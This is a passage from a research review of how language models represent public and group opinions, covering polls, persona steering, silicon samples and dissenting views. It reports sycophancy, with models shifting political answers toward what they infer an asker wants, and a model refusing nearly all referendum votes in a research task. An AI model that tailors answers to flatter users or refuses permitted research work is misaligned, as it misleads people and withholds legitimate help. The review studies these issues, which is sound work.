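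The objection strengthens the main negative finding, since a model that spreads its answers evenly or chooses them by letter does not represent the public. Its effect on the liberal lean of OpenAI's tuned models is less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the lean could also be an artefact. But in the shuffled test, text-davinci-003 still scored 0.708 with liberals and 0.639 with very conservative people, a slightly wider gap than before. The base model ada had the opposite ranking, with 0.787 for liberals and 0.809 for very conservative people. If both models had only been choosing by letter, they should have favoured the same groups, so the content of the questions probably explains at least part of the lean. "Modal collapse" also still describes text-davinci-003's behaviour, because a probability of 99% on one answer is far from an even spread, although the letter may have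 helped to determine which answer received it on any single question.

More recent tests suggest that larger instruction-tuned models do respond to content. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shuffled the answer options of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a social one. A model that chooses answers by their letter should then end up near the centre. The larger instruction-tuned models still ended up on the libertarian left, though the pattern was weaker in models that did not engage reliably with the statements.

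*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' responses to statements and their negations. GPT-4o-mini fully agreed that climate change is an important problem to address and fully disagreed that it is not. A model that ignored the wording would have given the same response to both. Grok-4.1-fast also reversed its answer on climate, but it disagreed with both a claim in favour of modern art and the negation of that claim. Models may have firm defaults on well-known political questions but less consistent ones on matters of taste.

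### Multiple choice and written answers

Few people ask a chatbot to answer with a letter, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would apply to ordinary writing. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that an instruction-tuned model's first-token probabilities often don't match the answer it goes on to write. A model might give the letter B the highest probability but, if allowed to continue, first comment on the question's difficulty and then choose C.

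Researchers can also ask a model to estimate, in words, what percentage of a group would give each answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares these estimates with the probabilities that the same model assigns to the answer letters, and measures how often the two disagree about which answer is most common. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can describe a split that it cannot reproduce. When the researchers gave a model a target split, such as 30/70, and asked for one answer at a time, it gave the same answer in over 94% of calls. Such a model might estimate well how a town was divided over a tax, but would give nearly the same answer every time if asked to play a hundred of the town's residents.

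Studies of written answers mostly find the same political direction as the multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment by Paul Röttger and colleagues in which models wrote about debated issues and expressed views closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models took part in role-played conversations over several turns. Seven scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned slightly right, but by no more than chance could explain.

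Models are much less consistent in how openly they take a side. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six models writing tasks on 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. OpenAI's GPT took the same position in at least half of its texts on 84 of the issues, more than any other model, but that position was neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them.

The *Washington Post* got a very different result when it asked six chatbots political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only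 left-leaning arguments in half its answers.

The Swedish and American tests used different issues, tasks and ways of classifying answers, so their results do not contradict each other. They suggest that we can guess from a model's multiple-choice answer which way its writing will lean, but not whether it will argue for that side or present both.

### Reruns on models of 2025 and 2026

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) is the closest recent repeat of OpinionQA. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave 1,540 questions from the same Pew polls to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered by choosing a letter, and they used the Wasserstein distance to determine whether its answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. Each model was closer to Democrats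 on 57–63% of the questions. The lean is modest because many of the questions barely divide the parties. On the 293 questions that divide them most, the share rose to 75–82%.

The researchers then took the 500 most divisive questions and varied only the opening sentence of the prompt, using lines such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Who the prompt says is asking | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
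|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The answer options stayed the same, so a preference for certain letters cannot explain the change. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute it to *sycophancy*, models' tendency to adapt their answers to what a user seems to want. By their measure, the conservative sentence moved the models about eight times as far as the progressive one, though the models' answers were already so close to those of Democrats that they had little room to move further in that direction.

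They argue that models infer who is asking even when the prompt doesn't say. When they asked the models to describe who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. A model might therefore give liberal answers because it expects liberal questioners.

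This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A model that favours the Democratic answer for some other reason might name its own answer when asked what the questioner wants. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the models could also have read "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. When the prompt described the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a survey, the answers moved less than a tenth as far to the right as they did for the conservative Republican. Most people who do not mention their politics would therefore probably get answers close to the default.

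The opinions a model gives also depend on the kind of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which asks Swiss candidates about policies such as a national minimum wage. He compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All 66 were left of the parliament's centre, and they generally agreed most with left-wing parties. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and told them to vote yes or no. On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, by 4 percentage points, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points.

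A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote. Grok 4.20 voted for only 3 of the 48 proposed changes and Mistral Large for 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. GPT-5.4 agreed with the Swiss electorate on 97.9% of the votes, but the results are public, and many of them may have been in its training data. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the comparison because it refused to vote 98% of the time when he gave it the German summaries. This tendency to refuse may also explain its even-handed answers to the *Washington Post*.

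Developers have also begun to measure and change their models' defaults. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). OpenAI counts a model as biased when it presents opinions as its own, covers one side better than the other or escalates a user's charged language. The figure comes from OpenAI's own test, and a model could do well on that test but still choose the Democratic answer whenever a pollster requires it to pick a multiple-choice option. The later *Washington Post* results for GPT-5.5 and the Pew results for GPT-5 do not refute OpenAI's figure, because they measured different things.

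The gap between old and young that OpinionQA reported has nearly closed in at least one later model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude 3.5 estimated in words how different age groups would answer and scored 92.1 out of 100 for people over 65 and 92.5 for those under 30. Mistral Large still did three points worse on the older group. Outside the United States, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that models matched the opinions of a few countries closely, or even too closely, and those of most countries less well.

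Models' answers still vary little. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects*, GPT-4o-mini's responses on climate change and vaccination did not vary at all. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their questions, the models usually chose the same letter each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* took 20 OpinionQA questions and described five people for each, then asked for each person's answer 50 times. In 57 of the 100 cases, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80 cases one answer accounted for more than 90%. The average entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was 0.145 nats, less than half the 0.325 nats of a group in which one person in ten disagrees. One real person would also tend to repeat an answer, but a short description fits thousands of people, who would not all agree.

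Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments with AI respondents, gives a similar account of the research. It says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate how much people disagree.

### Why matching the average says little about dissent

A model can get a high alignment score without ever expressing a minority view. Suppose that every question in a poll has two options and that people split 90/10 on each. A model that always gives the majority's answer would have to move a tenth of its probability one step to match the public, so it scores 0.90. None of the nine models in OpinionQA scored that high with any group. A developer trying to maximize this score would gain only 0.10 by adding the missing tenth, about as much as from a small improvement in how the model divides moderates on longer scales.

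A model can match the split of opinion on every question and still misrepresent dissenters, because their views come in combinations. Suppose that 10% of people think it is wrong to eat meat, and that the same people think it is wrong to wear leather. A model could give the minority's answer to each question exactly 10% of the time, but if it answered them independently, it would give both minority answers together only 1% of the time. Most of the objectors it simulated would object to only one of the two practices, which nobody in the poll does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore compares how answers to different questions go together, as well as the split on each one. This comes closer to testing whether a model can apply a view consistently across questions, but the correlations can still come from learned associations rather than from a reason that connects the cases.

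A default answer can also be a minority view without being dissent. In the *Washington Post* test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. The models may have been giving the usual answer of people who write about the subject or of the people who rated their answers. To find out whether the position was principled, a researcher would have to check what reasons the models gave and whether they applied the same reasons to other punishments, such as life imprisonment without parole.

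Barmettler's comparison gives some reason to doubt that defaults work in this way. The models favoured the left's policies on the questionnaire but voted with the centre on specific proposals. People do this too, often for good reasons, since someone can support climate policy and still think a particular law is badly drafted. But the models had to answer with a single word, so we can't tell from their votes whether they had such reasons.

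Consulting several models may not help someone find a dissenting view either. Barmettler compared the questionnaire answers of the leading model from each of 19 families and found an average agreement of 92.3%. On the same scale, agreement among Swiss politicians from the same party was 88.6%.

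## Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

People who want a minority view from a model can tell it to answer as a member of a group, such as a Mormon or a conservative. *Steerability* is how closely its answers then match the group's opinion distribution, whereas representativeness concerns the answers it gives when the prompt names no group.

A model can be steerable to two opposed groups, but its default answers cannot match both. Suppose that 80% of one party and 20% of another support a new law. On a question with two options, the alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the model's share of support and the party's. A model that gives 80% support by default scores 1.00 with the first party and 0.40 with the second. At 50% it scores 0.70 with both. No default can average more than 0.70 across the two parties, because between 20% and 80% any change that raises one score lowers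 the other by the same amount. A steerable model could score 1.00 with both by giving 80% support when the prompt describes a member of the first party and 20% when it describes a member of the second.

### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the optimistic case for steering. They studied GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, and objected to the habit of treating a model's bias as a single tilt. In their view, a model contains many distributions of answers, biased in many directions, and the prompt selects among them. They use the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. A model with high fidelity should meet four criteria:

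1. Its answers pass for human ones.
2. Readers can infer from an answer what sort of person the prompt described.
3. The answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. The links between answers, backgrounds and behaviour match those in comparable data from people.

To create what they call a silicon sample, a researcher turns each respondent in a real survey into a short first-person description and has the model answer as that person. This addresses the problem that people who write online are not typical of the population. A party's share of the vote is the sum, over every kind of person, of

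P(vote for the party | kind of person) × P(kind of person).

The survey supplies the second factor, so the model only has to get the first one right. Even if young people wrote 90% of the training text, the method would work as long as the model had learned how old people vote.

In their main test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each description used up to ten facts, such as race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and ended with an unfinished sentence like "In 2016, I voted for". They then compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the candidates' names. For 2016, the average probability of a Trump vote was 43.2%, and 47.7% of respondents had voted for him. For the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended, the average probability was 47.2%, and 41.2%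 of respondents had voted for him.

They then counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote and compared it with the vote of the person described. The two agreed for 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. The table gives some of the 2016 results. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Group | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
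|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 97% | 0.95 |
| Black respondents | 96% | 0.51 |
| Liberals | 95% | 0.25 |
| Conservatives | 86% | 0.66 |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 0.46 |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 62% | 0.25 |

The 95% agreement for liberals is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of them voted for Clinton and a program that always wrote "Clinton" would also agree with nearly all of them. The low kappa suggests that GPT-3 seldom identified the few liberals who voted for Trump. But Argyle and colleagues warn that kappa is unreliable when almost everyone votes the same way, so the test cannot show whether the model recognises a group's dissenters.

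GPT-3 did worst with independents. For 2020, its predictions matched the votes of only 53% of them, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues say that political scientists also expect these voters to be hard to predict. But the contrast with strong partisans suggests that much of GPT-3's success came from including the person's party in the description, since it takes little knowledge to predict that a strong Republican voted for Trump. When the researchers removed facts from the descriptions, they found that party predicted votes better than ideology did, though the other eight facts together still improved the predictions.

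GPT-3 could also write somewhat like a partisan. When given a description of a strong Republican and asked for four words to describe Democrats, it answered "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". Readers guessed the writer's party correctly 52.8% of the time for GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the time for lists by real people, compared with 33% for random guessing.

### Steering towards 22 groups

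Santurkar and colleagues got less encouraging results from OpinionQA. They tried to steer their nine models towards 22 groups, including Southerners, Hindus and people earning under $30,000, on 500 contentious questions. They named the group in one of three ways:

- as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question
- as a short reply to a question about the person's background
- as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group.

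For each question, they kept whichever prompt brought the model closest to the group's answers:

steerability towards *G* = (1/|*Q*|) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*c*</sub> *A*(*D*(*q*; *c*), *D*<sub>*G*</sub>(*q*))

Here *Q* is the set of questions, *c* is one of the three prompts for group *G*, *D*(*q*; *c*) is the model's distribution of answers after that prompt, *D*<sub>*G*</sub>(*q*) is the group's own distribution, and *A* is the alignment score.

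Every model except ada, a small base model, came somewhat closer to the groups. But a model usually improved by a similar amount for all of them, so it still did worse on the groups it had matched poorly by default. The remaining gaps between groups were smallest for text-davinci-002, but no model eliminated them.

Keeping the best of three prompts biases the measure upward. If differences in wording alone lead a model to score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 under the three prompts, the formula records 0.8, although the average is 0.7. The models had only one attempt at the default answers, so part of the improvement may come from having three. It is also unclear whether the models were responding to the group at all. Any description of a person, whichever group it named, might make a model's answers slightly more human, which would raise every group's score by a similar amount.

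### Does the label make a difference?

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, swapped the education labels in prompts to test whether a model responds to them. If it does, its answers should be closest to those of real postgraduates when the prompt describes a postgraduate, and furthest from them when it describes someone who never finished high school. Real groups disagree more the further apart they are in education, but the answers of Llama-2-7B, a small base model, did not follow this pattern.

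The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) this model and three other base models on SubPOP, a dataset that pairs 3,229 questions from Pew polls with the answers of 22 groups. For each question and group, the training penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the group's. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B's answers followed the human pattern, even though the training data covered only two of the six levels of education.

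The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' answers on OpinionQA, where lower is better.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Least successful of the three prompts | 0.195 | 0.209 |
| Most successful of the three prompts | 0.173 | 0.138 |
| After training on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| A fresh sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.031 |

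With the best prompt, Llama-2-7B's answers were barely closer to the groups' answers than an even spread would be, which fits Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that base models spread their answers almost evenly. Even the much larger Llama-3-70B, when instructed to pretend to belong to a group, was further from the groups' answers than an even spread. Training reduced the distance by 32–40% compared with the best prompt in all four models.

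The same comparison shows why training on whole distributions matters. Suh and colleagues also tried Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several models, each trained on a different community's writing. It reduced mistakes about a group's most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its distance was 0.285, much worse than that of an even spread.

The benefits of training on SubPOP carried over to the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and to groups missing from the training data. For example, SubPOP does not sort people by age, but training on it closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and the human limit for the four age groups. Suh and colleagues do not know why the training generalises so well, or whether it works for people who belong to several groups at once.

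Polls also offer little help with very small groups. If a movement has 5,000 members in the United States, a national poll of 10,000 adults will on average include fewer than one of them. A model would have to learn the movement's views from its writings or from what other people have written about it.

### Whom a demographic label helps

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned only base models. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared base models with instruction-tuned ones in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They tested 23 openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 pairs of a base model and its tuned version.

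The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, on a five-point scale. The researchers had 43,402 ratings of the same texts from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. They asked each model to rate a text first without a profile and then with one, such as "woman" or "Black". If the profile works, the second rating should be closer than the first to that group's ratings.

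Profiles brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the groups, though by only 0.014 on average. They improved 5 of the 12 tuned models, made no difference to 2 and made the other 5 worse. The average effect on tuned models was near zero because gains for some groups, such as White people and men, offset losses for others. The losses were largest for offensiveness. Ratings in the table run from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 1 ("very offensive").

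| Profile | How far the group's ratings differ from the average | How far the profile moved tuned models' ratings | Change in alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the tuned models rated them as more offensive when answering as a woman. Black people found the comments more offensive than average, and the models exaggerated this difference by about half. Using a profile that described a Black woman reduced alignment with Black women's ratings by 0.087, the largest effect in the study. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but profiles did not help them more than they helped smaller models.

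On politeness, the models had given the emails lower ratings than people did, and profiles helped mostly because they tended to raise those ratings, not because they reflected the groups' views. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. Asian people, for example, gave the emails lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings.

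Adding a profile can improve the score even when the model's answer leaves out a group's dissenters. In one case, four women rated a comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered as a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and "very offensive" almost zero. Its alignment score with the four women still rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Four people are too few to establish what women think of the comment, but the same formula produced the averages above.

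### Matching the shares with people who do not exist

These scores treat each question separately, so a model can match the share of a group that gives each answer and still get the combinations of answers wrong, as in the example of meat and leather. Suppose a church has 100 members, of whom 20 refuse military service and 30 refuse to swear oaths in court. All 20 who refuse military service also refuse to swear oaths, because both refusals come from reading the Sermon on the Mount literally. The table compares the church with two models that each simulate 100 members.

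| Members who refuse | Church | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Only military service | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Only oaths | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Neither | 70 | 56 | 50 |

Both models score 1.00 on each question. None of the church's pacifists would swear an oath, but 14 of Model 1's 20 pacifists would, because it answers the questions independently, and all of Model 2's would. From the two shares alone, we can tell only that between 0 and 20 members refuse both to fight and to swear an oath.

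A model can keep the two refusals connected if it answers both questions in one conversation, because its first answer becomes part of the context for the second. The share who refuse both is then

P(refuse service) × P(refuse oaths | refuse service) = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2,

provided the model has learned that the church's pacifists do not swear. SubPOP's training gives a model no incentive to learn this, because it compares distributions one question at a time.

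Argyle and colleagues came closer to testing such connections. They gave GPT-3 a real person's answers to eleven survey questions, asked it for the twelfth, and compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in people and in the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of association differed by an average of only 0.026. But since eleven of the twelve answers came from a real person, most of the simulated person's coherence was already in the prompt.

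*Beyond Marginal Distributions* shows that a model can match the share of a group giving each answer more closely without better matching the connections between answers to different questions. It used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare a persona prompt with OpinionGPT as ways of steering Phi-3-mini, a small model, towards ten groups. OpinionGPT is a set of versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit forums where, for example, Germans or older people answer questions. The fine-tuned versions matched the answer shares better than the persona prompt did for eight of the ten groups.

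The researchers then calculated how strongly answers to each pair of questions were related, and correlated the models' results with those for people. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model reproduced the human pattern. The fine-tuned versions scored 0.09 and the persona prompts 0.16, while two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.999. When the researchers grouped the questions into twelve topics, the persona prompts rose to 0.24 and the fine-tuned versions fell to about zero.

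However, these correlations come from the ten groups' average answers, so they do not show whether any one simulated person is coherent. Suppose 40% of a second church's members refuse military service and 60% refuse oaths. Both shares are higher than in the first church, so the two refusals are correlated across churches whether or not the same members make them. A model could reproduce that correlation even if its simulated members were incoherent. Phi-3-mini did not reproduce even the group-level correlations, though it is much smaller than the models most people use.

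There is less evidence about large models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of producing silicon samples with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and examined how answers relate to one another. The faster method was at least as good as the slower one, but both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

### Describing beliefs instead of naming a group

Current models' answers shift much more when a prompt spells out what a person believes. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (May 2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave a 70-item political questionnaire to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The models answered it first without a persona and then with each of twelve personas. These were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, with three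 levels of intensity for each position. Each persona description was 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe".

The persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. Bućan and colleagues note that the persona figures are high partly because they chose personas from across the political range. The low figure for models is more informative, since a model that resisted some of the personas would have scored differently from the others. The most authoritarian persona moved the average score from about 56 to about 6 on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty). Six of the seven models leaned left and progressive by default, so a model's default is a poor guide to which views it can give on request.

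This is good evidence that models can repeat a recorded dissenting tradition, at least when they only have to choose an answer. If a prompt described the beliefs of the Philadelphia Quaker of 1850, a current model would probably choose his answers to questions about slavery and war, even where its default answers differed. It could probably also answer some questions that the prompt did not cover, since a 250-word persona cannot settle all 70 items. But socialism and libertarianism are among the most written-about outlooks in politics, so the training text probably contained their answers to many of the items, and little-known traditions would be a harder test.

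A detailed persona also gives the model much of what a user might want from it. A 200-word description of what Quakers believed in 1850 already contains beliefs that the model would have to supply itself if the prompt said only "a Quaker in 1850". The name of a religious or political movement may work better than a label such as "woman", because a movement's members share a doctrine and have often written it down. The same is true of "strong Republican", the kind of label that worked best for GPT-3. None of these experiments tried the name of a small movement.

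Models also did less well with unusual combinations of views. Bućan and colleagues wrote further personas that specified two positions. All seven models matched the familiar combinations (left-wing and progressive, right-wing and traditional) more closely than the unusual ones (left-wing and traditional, right-wing and progressive), by 5.8 to 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Another persona was described as favouring free markets and strong authority, with no mention of social customs, but every model gave traditional answers about customs as well. The questionnaire may be partly responsible, because its economic and social items may not be independent.

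Many dissenting traditions combine views that seldom go together today. A strict Quaker in 1850 might have wanted to free every slave immediately and also disapproved of music, novels and the theatre. A model that filled in his opinions from combinations common today might make him uniformly progressive or traditional. This error would be hard to notice in a questionnaire about slavery alone, because a modern liberal would choose the same answers for different reasons.

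## People who disagree with their own group

Naming a group in a prompt makes that group's usual opinions more likely. To answer as a member who disagrees with the group, a model has to set aside the usual opinion on one question while still using the rest of the description. For example, an Afrikaner who opposed apartheid still spoke Afrikaans and might have gone to the same church as the people he criticised. Answering this way is the closest thing to dissent that researchers have measured, but it is not the same, because people can hold an unusual view without objecting to any norm, and researchers have mostly checked which side a model takes, not the reasons it gives.

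Many people disagree with their own political group on some issue. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), Liu, Diab and Fried calculated from a Pew survey that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A model that cannot represent such a mix of views would misdescribe nearly half of these Americans.

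### Liberals who want a larger army

Liu and colleagues call a description an *incongruous persona* if one of its traits makes another less likely. A liberal who wants a much larger military is incongruous, and a conservative who wants one is congruous. They built both kinds from OpinionQA's polls:

1. Turn the answers at the two ends of a question's scale into opposing stances, such as wanting a much larger or a much smaller military.
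2. Rank the stances by how far two groups differ on them. The pairs of groups were liberals and conservatives, Black and White people, and women and men.
3. Drop any stance that fewer than 25% or more than 75% of respondents share, or that fewer than 5% of a group hold.
4. Attach each remaining stance to both groups in the pair.

This produced 60 stances, 20 for each pair of groups. "Incongruous" is relative here. If 70% of women and 55% of men hold a view, a man who holds it counts as incongruous even though most men agree with him. Some of these personas may therefore not hold a minority view.

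Seven models then wrote 50 statements for each prompt that the person described would agree with and other people would not, for a total of 105,000. GPT-4 chose which of the two opposing stances each statement was more likely to support. A model's score is the percentage of its statements that supported the stance in the prompt. Human raters checked 1,200 of GPT-4's choices and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa = 0.81). The table shows the average scores.

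| Subject | No group named | Congruous group | Incongruous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The gap between congruous and incongruous personas averages 9.7 percentage points. When the prompt named no group, the models could express these stances well enough (first column). Adding a group that usually holds the stance made almost no difference, but one that usually rejects it lowered the score. On politics, the odds that a statement supported the assigned stance fell from about 11:1 to about 3:1.

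The prompt always stated the person's view outright, so a good predictor should hardly react to the political label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralised from the group, which fits the finding that the gap was larger for stances that divided the groups more. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because a real liberal who wants a larger army might hedge, and a hedged statement is easier to assign to the wrong side. In one case, GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about a statement that undocumented immigrants should be able to become citizens, but only after a rigorous background check and a large fine.

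OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had the highest steerability scores. It supported the right stance in 100% of its statements for congruous political personas and 83.5% for incongruous ones, and had almost no gap on race or gender. Its statements were also the least varied. On a measure of how much a model's statements for the same prompt differed in meaning, GPT-3.5 scored 0.186, while the other six models scored between 0.353 and 0.535. The steerability score does not capture this, because a model that wrote one suitable sentence fifty times would score 100%. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites newer work by Xiao and colleagues with a similar result, in which the models that kept most closely to each persona produced the most polarised populations.

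A model's default opinions barely predicted which dissenters it could portray. When models chose between two opposing stances in a multiple-choice test, the stance they chose was the easier one to steer them towards only 51.5% of the time.

All seven models are now obsolete, but the problem persists. Bućan and colleagues tested commercial models in May 2026 and also found that familiar combinations of views worked better than unusual ones.

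### Training a model on individual people

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to reduce the problem by training. They argue that a description in a prompt loses its influence as a conversation grows, while ordinary fine-tuning averages away people's oddities. Their method, QuirkyMind, uses short descriptions of real Pew respondents, such as a conservative with an income between $50,000 and $60,000, together with answers that each person gave. It has three stages:

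1. Encode the description both as ordinary text and as a single vector, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. A small network turns the vector into extra inputs for the language model.
2. Go through the person's answers one at a time, alternating between two kinds of training. One moves the model's internal representation of the person towards the answer he gave, and the other makes that answer more likely as text.
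3. Train a small set of added weights for the final task, leaving the original model unchanged.

The first kind of training in stage 2 minimises

loss = −ln [ exp(*s*(*r*)) / Σ<sub>*r*′</sub> exp(*s*(*r*′)) ]

where *r* is the answer the person gave, the sum covers all the answers on offer, and *s* measures how similar an answer's vector is to the model's representation of the person. The loss falls when the representation is closer to the person's own answer than to the alternatives, even if hardly anyone else in the group would give that answer.

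Chu and colleagues tested whether three small models could pick the answer that a person outside the training data had given to a new question. This is harder than Liu and colleagues' task, where the prompt stated the view, and it comes closer to completing a viewpoint. A case was incongruous if the person's answer differed from their group's most common answer, as it did in 61% of the 9,106 cases in the full dataset.

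| Model | Congruous: before → after | Incongruous: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% → 35.4% | 28.4% → 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3% → 39.8% | 27.8% → 36.5% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 28.5% → 40.6% | 26.8% → 38.2% |

Accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.4 points on incongruous cases but rose more on congruous ones, so the gap between the two widened for all three models, from at most 1.7 points to as much as 3.3. The method seems to have improved predictions about individuals in general rather than specifically about dissenters. The models still got more than 60% of the incongruous cases wrong, compared with 75% for random guessing among four options.

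The gains are also uncertain. QuirkyMind was given more of each person's earlier answers than the untrained models were, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than the training. The figures for Llama are also inconsistent. Chu and colleagues report 48.4% accuracy on politics overall, which cannot be an average of the 17.9% they report for congruous cases and the 12.3% for incongruous ones.

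Chu and colleagues also sorted about 400 errors by type. In 36% of them, the model drifted towards generic answers as the conversation went on. In another 12.5%, it replaced a person's real combination of conflicting views with a consistent set, for example by making a social liberal who supports military spending liberal on military spending too. They suspect that training for consistency encourages this second error. But a principled dissenter may apply her reasons consistently and still reach a combination of views that few other people hold.

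### Speaking as a member or as an outsider

A model can take the right side and still sound like someone imitating the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested for this by comparing models with both members and outsiders. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as "Black woman". For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants.

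In the summer of 2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, telling each model to answer as someone with a particular identity. Some questions asked what life in America is like for a person with that identity. Others asked about political topics such as immigration, or whether certain messages were offensive. All the questions were open-ended.

The researchers then checked whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. They used six measures, such as how many words two answers share and how similar their meanings are. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table counts the comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'.

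| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to outsiders in just over half the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. There was no clear pattern for the offensive messages. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

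Wang and colleagues call this *misportrayal*. They attribute it to online text rarely identifying its author's race or disability, and to outsiders often being the ones who write about an identity when it is mentioned. For example, White people seldom mention being White, while outsiders often discuss people who are blind or non-binary.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Members' answers often did not differ significantly from outsiders' answers, and where the two are nearly alike, it matters little which one a model is closer to. The difference was clearer for some identities, including Black people and Black women.

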